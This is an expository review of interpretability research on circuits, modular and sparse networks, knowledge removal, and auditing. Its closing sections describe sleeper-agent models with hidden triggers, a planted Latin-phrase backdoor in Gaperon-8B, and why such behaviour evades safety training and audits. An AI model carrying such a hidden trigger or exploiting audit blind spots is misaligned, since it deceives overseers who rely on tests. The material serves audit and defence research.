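Patching thousands of edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between each part's clean and corrupt activations by the gradient of the output. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges until the circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour, generally at least 80%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual measure, called faithfulness:

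f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If m is 4 for G, 3 for C and −1 for ∅, faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Faithfulness measures sufficiency, and it depends on which parts of the network the researcher leaves in place. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every selected node, including edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

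### Does removing a circuit damage only its own task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the most direct test of separability. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts:

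necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Removing that much of a network would do some damage whichever parts were removed, so the random set has the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks as the circuit. If the intact model answers 90% of prompts correctly, and accuracy falls to 81% without the random set and to 27% without the circuit, necessity is (81 − 27)/90 = 0.6.

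To test whether the damage is specific to the task, Li and Subramani took the drop on each task from removing its own circuit and subtracted the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits. This difference, the specificity gap, is close to zero if removing another task's circuit does as much harm as removing the task's own. They repeated the tests with individual feed-forward neurons as the nodes, and with a second scoring method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

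| Nodes | Scoring method | Share of one prompt's circuit that recurs (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and blocks | edge attribution | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| heads and blocks | relevance | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| neurons | edge attribution | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| neurons | relevance | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks recur across prompts, but performance on a task drops nearly as much when another task's circuit is removed as when the task's own circuit is removed. This is partly because deleting one feed-forward block removes thousands of neurons that may serve many tasks.

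Neurons show the reverse pattern. Each prompt's circuit contains a tenth of the model's neurons, and 3.9% of those are recurring, meaning they appear in the circuits of at least half the prompts. The recurring set is therefore at most 0.8% of the model's neurons. Removing a task's recurring set hurts that task far more than removing another task's set does, which is fairly strong evidence of separability. But about 96% of the neurons that score highly for a given prompt are outside the recurring set, so the set does not describe the whole computation.

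In one exception, removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. This is less surprising given that the circuit earlier researchers found for the task in GPT-2 small consists only of attention heads. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder entries as nodes in one model, Gemma 2 2B. These were about as specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often.

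The results also affect how to interpret overlap between circuits. Li and Subramani recount that Merullo and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Such overlap could mean that the two tasks share an algorithm or that every task needs those heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

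Of the six tasks that Li and Subramani tested, addition came closest to having a separable circuit of heads and blocks. They compared the circuits in pairs and removed the nodes that were in one circuit but not the other. Removing addition's exclusive nodes eliminated an average of 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive nodes reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

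### One task can use several mechanisms

A circuit search returns one circuit for a whole set of prompts, even if the model handles those prompts in different ways. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model must identify which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit could perform the other task.

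A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks nevertheless produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. These scores were at least as high as those of the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of the single circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit. The remaining 2% were in neither, so a faithful circuit can be two sub-networks joined together.

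Rai and colleagues then looked for such mixtures inside ordinary tasks. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

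This limits recurrence within a task, although 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. All the variants of a sequence-copying task transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the prompts by their edge scores, then searching for a separate circuit for each group. A transfer test is still needed to check whether the groups reflect separate mechanisms.

### Small groups of neurons

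Another approach starts from a single prompt and uses an attribution graph to trace the answer back through the parts of the network that contributed to it. Anthropic published such graphs for a production model in March 2025. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later used an attribution graph to select 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B, which had answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing these neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead gave "Scar" a probability of 0.91.

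*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts this example and investigates what such a demonstration can establish. One experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions.

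By these standards, the group looks like a small circuit for capital cities, but setting its activations to zero removed a constant signal that the model relied on, not information about Paris or Stockholm. The activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with their values from other capital questions had practically no effect. A random control can't reveal this, so a researcher also has to replace the activations with values from other inputs.

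Yavuz then tested two-step questions like the riddle in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing 12 neurons' activations with their values from the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. The effect carried over to rephrased versions of the same question but was much weaker on other questions, so these groups of neurons do depend on content. But even here, activations from an unrelated question substantially reduced the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is simple disruption.

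### Working sub-networks in random weights

Researchers can also search for a sub-network by learning a mask that keeps or deletes each weight but doesn't otherwise change it. Csordás and colleagues (2021) and Lepori and colleagues (2023) used learned masks to look for parts of trained networks that handle separate subtasks. However, a mask search can succeed even when the trained network has no such parts.

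Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, demonstrated this with networks that had never been trained. Their method gives every weight w a score s, uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, and updates the scores:

s ← s − α (∂L/∂I) Z w

Z is the activation that the weight multiplies, ∂L/∂I is the rate at which the error changes with the receiving unit's input, and α is the step size. The score rises if the weight's contribution would reduce the error, so a deleted weight can return. The weights keep their random values throughout.

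On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the search kept 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a wide 50-layer network. This sub-network classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, making it as accurate as a fully trained network with 21.8 million weights. Its weights were random and differed only in sign within each layer. With normally distributed random weights, accuracy was 68%.

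Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good sub-networks should exist. If each of S sub-networks has a tiny probability q of working, the probability that none works is about (1 − q)ˢ. With q at one in a million and ten million sub-networks, this is only 0.005%, and the number of sub-networks grows very quickly with the size of the network. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, so the mask itself has plenty of room to store what the search has learned.

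A successful mask is therefore not evidence that the trained network uses the selected sub-network. One control is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and count only how much better the trained network does. Another is to delete the sub-network from the trained model and check whether the model loses the behaviour. An untrained network can't pass this test because it has no behaviour to lose. Restricting the search to a few hundred heads and blocks also helps, because it leaves far fewer choices for constructing a new solution.

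### When other parts compensate

Removal experiments can also miss a part that the network uses, because other parts compensate for its loss, as in the hydra effect. For example, work on indirect object identification found backup heads that take over when the main heads are removed.

Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup head adds 3 only if the first head adds nothing. Removing either head alone leaves the score unchanged, so both seem unnecessary. Removing both lowers it by 3. In the terms introduced at the beginning, the first head contributes to the answer but is not needed for it.

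Two controls separate these possibilities. One is to remove parts in combination, which reveals the main head and its backup as a pair. The other is to remove the main head while holding all later parts at their values from the intact run, which shows the main head's own contribution because the backup cannot react. Bushnaq and colleagues use adversarial masks to extend the first control to thousands of weight components, searching for the most harmful combination of removals.

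Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. If the neurons backed one another up, changing several together would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the two-step questions the combined effect was smaller, about 80% of the sum, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from additivity. This is evidence against compensation inside these groups, but not in the network as a whole, because Yavuz chose the neurons for their individual effects and so would have missed any that have an effect only when something else fails.

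### When several circuits pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked every possible circuit in a network small enough to allow it. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly. For each of these circuits, they also listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates, and found an average of 536. This gave 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

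Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which may limit the problem, but nobody has shown by how much.

The test in this experiment was lenient. It checked that a circuit was sufficient but not that it was minimal, so some of the 85 circuits could be the same circuit with different idle connections attached. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity, and they see no good reason to reject a candidate because it has one more node. They suggest also requiring evidence that the parts left out of a circuit have no effect. They also consider a pragmatic answer, which is to accept any explanation that lets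 people predict and control the network.

Larger models have the same problem. In 17 of the 28 cases where Yavuz changed an answer, the 12 neurons contained two non-overlapping sets, each enough to change it. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when its preference was stronger (4 of 13). A weak preference is easy to overturn in many ways, so the two sets may reflect how easy the answer is to change more than how the model computes it.

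Different circuits can also be different samples of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but the edges specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

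Compensation helps explain this. If a signal can take either of two routes, a search can delete one but not both, and small differences in the prompts may determine which one remains. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that used separate groups of parts. The tests correctly identified those circuits as different in both structure and function.

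Mahale varied the method instead of the prompts, with less reassuring results. He searched for the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small using many combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits shared 4% or less of their combined edges. The most common result (41%) was a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) was a small circuit in the late layers.

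Differences in circuit size explain some of the low overlap. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can share at most 1% of the combined edges with a 1,000-edge circuit. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, they still differed 27% of the time in whether the early, middle or late layers dominated. Random circuits differed 38% of the time, so the searches did better than chance, but not well enough to locate the behaviour reliably. The study covers one small model and one task.

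These results make transfer tests more informative than comparing edges. Two circuits with few edges in common may do the same thing, and one circuit may combine two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select, which removes some of the arbitrary choices.

### When a router would select one circuit per task

For a mixture-of-experts model, the ideal case is a router that sends each task to its own expert. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that a transformer with one layer can work this way. In their model of language, a task consists of sentence templates and a table of facts. One task might have the template "_ is in _." with the facts Paris–France and Madrid–Spain, and another "_ is spoken widely in _." with English–Canada and Hindi–India.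 Their transformer predicts the next word in three steps:

1. One attention head produces a vector that depends on the template and the position in it, but not on the subject. A second head produces a vector that depends only on the subject.
2. The router reads only the template vector and selects the expert for that task.
3. The expert either supplies the next word of the template or looks up the fact about the subject.

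The expert for a task needs at most L × T + N neurons, where L is the length of the longest template, T is the number of templates in the task, and N is larger than the number of facts in any task. In the example, L is 7 (counting the full stop), T is 1 and N can be 3, so 10 neurons are enough. Adding more tasks of similar size would not make this expert larger. Removing the expert would eliminate the network's ability to do its task but leave the other tasks intact, although all the tasks share the two attention heads.

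A dense network can achieve the same separation. Nandakumar and colleagues prove this by giving the units for each task large negative biases that keep them at zero during every other task. Each task's circuit then gives exactly the same output as the full model on that task's sentences.

The conditions are demanding:

- The words so far must identify the task. After "Paris is" and "English is", a router that ignores the subject can't tell the two example tasks apart.
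- Every task needs its own expert, and the router must select only one expert at a time.
- The residual stream must be wide enough to give every position in every template an independent direction. With 1,000 templates of seven tokens, the construction uses 14,000 dimensions. Superposition, which makes real networks hard to divide, therefore doesn't arise.

The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer models on facts from a public database, including a case with 20 tasks and 7 experts. With the prediction error alone, or with a load-balancing penalty, the router spread each task over many experts. It sent each task mainly to one expert only when they added a penalty based on task labels:

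L = −(1/n) Σ log p(x, eₓ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(x, eₓ) is the router's probability of sending token x to eₓ, the expert the researchers had assigned to its task. Accuracy was similar with all three kinds of training, so training to predict the next word did little to make the router sort tokens by task.

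## Training networks so that their parts come apart

Ordinary training may leave a network's parts mixed simply because, as in Nandakumar and colleagues' experiments, separating them does not reduce the prediction error. Several groups have changed the training of larger models to favor separation and measured how much performance is lost.

### One expert for each source of text

The most direct method is to decide before training which part of the network will handle which inputs. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward layer of a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers, product reviews and Reddit comments. A DEMix layer has no learned router. During training, all of a document's tokens go to the expert for its labeled source, while the attention layers and vocabulary vectors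 are shared across all documents.

With 125 million parameters per processor, DEMix had an average perplexity of 18.4, compared with 19.9 for an ordinary model trained on the same balance of sources. At 1.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model did slightly better, with 13.6 against 13.8. The fixed boundaries helped with computer science papers and product reviews but hurt with web text, news and Reddit comments, which overlap more with other sources.

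To soften the boundaries, Gururangan and colleagues blended the experts at run time. Each expert's weight is the probability that the text comes from its source:

gⱼ = p(text so far | j) p(j) / Σ p(text so far | i) p(i)

An expert that has predicted the text well so far gets more weight. Blending the experts this way lowered the largest model's perplexity on familiar sources to 13.4, but an ordinary model of that size did equally well when a label at the start of each text named its source.

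A developer can switch off a part of such a network. In the smallest model, removing a source's expert raised average perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5. A model trained without the source scored 30.6, so removal had most of the effect of never training on it. Removal does not guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared layers also learned from the source.

People can also divide a network by topic. In one design, users name the topics that interest them, each topic gets its own sub-network, and a gate activates only a few sub-networks for each input. These models performed about as well as less interpretable ones on text, time series and tables. A user study with 56 teachers found their explanations more useful than those of other interpretable designs, but that does not show whether the sub-networks can work alone.

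### Groups of experts that form by themselves

Source labels are coarse, and someone has to supply them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, rely only on the boundaries between documents, since most documents stay within one domain. Their mixture-of-experts model changes the routing during training:

1. It averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document.
2. It keeps the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
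3. It rescales each token's probabilities within the pool to add up to 1, and the token chooses its experts from the pool alone.

Suppose the averages for four experts are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and d is 2. The pool is then experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go to expert 3, but here it goes to expert 2, whose rescaled probability is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

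Training sets the pool size, d, at random for each document, so the model learns to work with pools of many sizes. Balancing load within small groups of texts would conflict with a shared pool, so EMO balances expert use across many documents at once, which lets different documents use different experts.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and runs 8 of its 128 experts per token. Wang and colleagues trained it and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens each. With all experts available, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 points higher on the fifth, MMLU. EMO therefore seems to perform slightly worse overall, although Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched.

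The models differed far more when Wang and colleagues deleted most of the experts. For each subject area, they ran sample questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. The table gives scores for EMO and for a standard model trained with document pools only for its final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | Late switch, MMLU | EMO, school mathematics |
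|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% | 6.9% |

The standard model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and 15 with 16. With all its experts it scores 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so a 15-point loss leaves it barely better than chance. EMO keeps over 90% of its margin above chance with 32 experts and a little over 60% with 8.

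The two models share an architecture and training data, so the difference between them comes from the training objective. Ordinary training evidently did not concentrate what the model needs for a subject in a small group of experts, although a model organised that way can predict text nearly as well. Switching objectives late in training produced part of the effect, so some of this organisation can develop after most of the training is done.

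The groups also follow subject matter. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's clusters corresponded to topics such as health or US politics, while the standard model's corresponded to word types such as prepositions and proper names. They also compared expert use across 24 kinds of web document. In the standard model, most pairs of document types had similar patterns of use, but in EMO the patterns were much more distinct, especially in later layers.

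Small subsets of experts did worse than smaller models trained from scratch on MMLU's miscellaneous category. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it isn't a single domain, which is reasonable for a test of specialised use. The poor result is also evidence that the groups are specialised. However, all these experiments keep one group and delete the rest, so they don't show whether deleting the biology experts would damage only biology.

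MoE-X and Monet are instead designed so that each expert is interpretable or responds to a single concept. Wang and colleagues object that such designs do not ensure that a subset of experts can work without the others.

### Sending what a model learns to chosen weights

Gradient routing aims at removal from the start. Training normally runs a network forward to find its error, then backward to work out how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass alone and block parts of the backward pass, depending on the data. For an activation a, they write

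output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through, so the output is always a. Through this path, the example updates the weights that produced a if the mask m is 1, but not if m is 0. A developer can choose the masks so that virology text, for instance, trains only a few designated units, and can delete those units after training.

Cloud and colleagues tried this in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the designated units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on a set of virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone did not harm virology more than ordinary text.

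The selective effect appeared only after repair. They trained the damaged model for 32 steps on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with up to 20 steps on two virology examples. The error on virology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Excluding the 20 chosen tokens from the measurement barely changed the result, so the units had learned more about virology than just those words.

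Cloud and colleagues call this spread *absorption*. Once training on a few labelled examples has built useful features in the designated units, those features also help to predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

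Absorption matters because labels are rarely complete. Data filtering, the main alternative, removes unwanted text before training but misses any that is unlabelled. In a small model trained on children's stories, gradient routing removed stories about forests more effectively than filtering whenever some of those stories were unlabelled. When all of them were labelled, the filtered model was more resistant to relearning them. DEMix-style experts failed with incomplete labels because the expert that was meant to be kept also trained on all the unlabelled forest stories. Gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, and more so when it was applied to more of the data.

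The method can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach two kinds of square in a grid, diamonds and ghosts, and routed learning about each kind to its own expert. The trainers could see which kind the agent had reached only in some episodes. When they could see this for 5% of squares, the diamond expert alone performed about as well as other methods did with 30%.

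### Cleaner removal

Later versions reduce the damage by training the network to work without the part that the developer will delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each block of a 254-million-parameter model. They trained it on Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
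- A tenth of the other articles ran with those weights set to zero, so the model had to manage without them.
- All remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way.

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removed more knowledge of biology than filtering the biology articles out of the training data did, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. On general subjects, the network performed like one trained with 5% or 6% less compute.

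Shilov and colleagues then retrained the model on biology. It took 350 steps to match a model that had never lost the subject. A model trained on strictly filtered data, with medicine, chemistry and earth science removed as well as biology, took the same number. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles knowledge after training, took only 50. Part of the advantage over filtering out only biology may be due to the model being slightly weaker. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a biology-filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

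They also measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the network, using a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the removal, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, the leakage would have been 100% by definition.

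Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several removable subjects in one model. Beside each ordinary feed-forward layer, they place a small module for each subject:

h_out = Core(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

Each mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. A virology text turns on the virology module and always updates it, but only sometimes updates the core. A general text always updates the core and sometimes runs with a random module on, which trains the core to work with or without that module. After training, the operator chooses which modules to turn on.

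Like Bushnaq and colleagues, Roland and colleagues express prediction error as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same error. Their small model of children's stories scored 94% on general performance, compared with 96% for models trained on filtered data. It averaged 95% on topics whose modules were switched on. When the module for stories about deadlines was switched off, the score on those stories fell to 61%, compared with 65% under filtering. The score stayed this high because predicting any story depends largely on general knowledge of language.

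A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language. It came close to matching separate models trained on filtered data on every measure, using a fifth of their total training compute. When only half the data was labeled, performance on removed subjects fell to 60%, compared with 85% under filtering. The modules also worked well together, even though they had never all been active at once during training.

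### Forcing most weights to zero

The methods described so far separate broad subjects into different parts of a network, but the computations within each part can still be as entangled as those in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) try to disentangle the individual connections. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep fewer weights as training proceeds, until only about one in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread one computation over many other units.

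The researchers trained these OpenAI models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the error below a set limit. Removing a node means fixing its activation at its average value. A node is a small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

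The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

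The removal test is important because a successful mask can be misleading, as the experiments with random weights showed. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. But the circuit is not fully isolated, because its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them.

Another circuit determines how many brackets close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error on long lists, which suggests that they share at least part of the sparse model's method.

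*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. Some of this extra computation could be avoidable, since current hardware handles scattered zeros inefficiently and the training leaves many neurons permanently inactive. But Gao and colleagues expect that such networks will never approach the efficiency of dense ones.

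### How the trained divisions do on the three tests

| Training method | Sparse use | Recurrence | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | one expert of eight in training | set by source labels | removal comes close to never training on the source |
| EMO | 8 experts of 128 per token | groups follow topics without labels | small groups work alone; no removal test |
| Gradient routing with modules | core always on, modules optional | set by subject labels | removal comes close to data filtering |
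| Weight sparsity | few nonzero weights, the same for every input | small circuit for each task tested | circuits are sufficient and necessary for their tasks |

A network can have separable parts without the input selecting among them. In the designs of Shilov and of Roland, the operator chooses which parts to switch off, and every input then runs through all the remaining parts. In 2020, Havasi and colleagues gave a dense image classifier several images at once, with a separate output for each, and it developed nearly independent sub-networks. An image's position in the input determined which sub-network handled it, regardless of what the image showed.

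EMO comes closest to a network that behaves as a set of sub-networks selected by the input, because its router selects recurring groups according to content without anyone having to define them. It still lacks results for the removal half of the separability test. The gradient-routing experiments provide such results, but for divisions that people chose.

The losses in performance and efficiency suggest that ordinary training leaves two different kinds of separation undone. Separating broad subjects sacrifices little, a point or two on most tests for EMO and about 5% of compute for Shilov and colleagues. Absorption suggests that ordinary learning even reinforces such a division once something has started it. Separating individual connections is very inefficient, as one would expect if dense networks get much of their efficiency from sharing weights between computations. Poor hardware support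 also contributes to that inefficiency, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the sharing helps.

### Do the divisions hold in larger models?

In these experiments, removing a subject worked better in larger models. Leakage in the bilingual experiment fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened with size, closely tracking the gap in models trained on filtered data. They suggest that larger models learn more material specific to each subject, which general text cannot replace.

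There is less evidence for the largest models in this range. Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each size from 2 billion parameters up, and their 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it retained, which they attribute to poorly matched training settings. That model has about a tenth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4 uses for each token. EMO's main comparison covers one model size, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

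Most of the removal experiments also used dense transformers, but many large models are mixtures of experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge in mixture-of-experts models into removable experts.

Roland and colleagues did not test whether their divisions survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Greater size also can't solve the problem of overlapping subjects. Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for making a biological weapon. When two abilities depend on the same knowledge, a module that contains it has to be on for both or off for both.

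## What follows for interpreting and auditing a model

An audit examines a model to find out what it can or will do, including behaviour it does not show by default. If different inputs activate different parts of a network, a test is evidence only about the parts its inputs activate. In a model built with removable modules, an auditor can test the model with each module on and off. In any other model, the auditor has to find inputs that activate each part, and some of those inputs may be very rare.

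### How many prompts it takes to reach a rare part

Suppose a part of the network matters on 1 prompt in 100,000. The chance that n random prompts all miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/100,000)

If about one prompt in 100,000 reaches a particular part of the network, a test with 10,000 prompts misses that part about 90% of the time. The test would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. A service that answers a million prompts a day would reach it about ten times a day.

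A test prompt can reach the part without revealing a problem. If only one in ten of the prompts that reach it gets a bad answer, the auditor needs about 3 million prompts for the same chance of seeing one. If a test of 10,000 prompts produces no bad answers, the auditor can conclude only that they occur on fewer than about 1 prompt in 3,300, at 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that every prompt is an independent random draw from the population to which the 1 in 100,000 figure applies. A hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one independent draw than to a hundred. A test set of exam questions may never activate a part of the network that customers' emails activate every day.

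Someone who plants a cue doesn't choose it at random either. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. An auditor who drew nine tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a 1 in 10⁴⁵ chance of producing that phrase.

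Targeted search helps by making the relevant prompts more common. If it makes them 1,000 times as common, 300 targeted prompts are as good as 300,000 untargeted ones. But the auditor rarely knows this factor, so a search that finds nothing puts no firm upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs.

The number of parts that a test has used is not a useful measure of its coverage, because a few inputs can use nearly all of them. A page of text can activate nearly all the experts in a layer, and 16 texts activated nearly all the last-layer units in Wild and Anderson's model. Software testers face the same problem, since a test can execute every line of a program and still miss the combination of lines that fails.

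Forecasting can stretch a small sample further. A query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test query and extrapolate from the ten riskiest. In their model of the risk, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

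| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

In this invented example the factor is two-thirds. When Jones and colleagues used 900 real queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same population, and that the risk of the worst queries grows smoothly. An exact password would probably defeat it, because queries without the password might not show any raised risk to extrapolate from.

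### Rare behaviour in commonly used parts

Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2024 by training "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a particular cue appears. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour remained after standard safety training. Training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

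Evidence from Gaperon suggests that such behaviour shares some attention heads with ordinary language processing, which makes an auditor's work harder than if it occupied its own rarely used sub-network. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that carried most of the trigger's effect and the ten that carried the language of ordinary French or German text. Across three model sizes, the two lists shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance.

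Removing the shared heads made German text much harder to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they default to it. The overlap is therefore better established than the heads' causal role.

The trigger also left little trace in the model's representation of language, where an auditor might look for it. In Gaperon-8B, simple classifiers that detect a text's language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. The signal travelled along other directions in the activations, and the model converted it into French only near the output.

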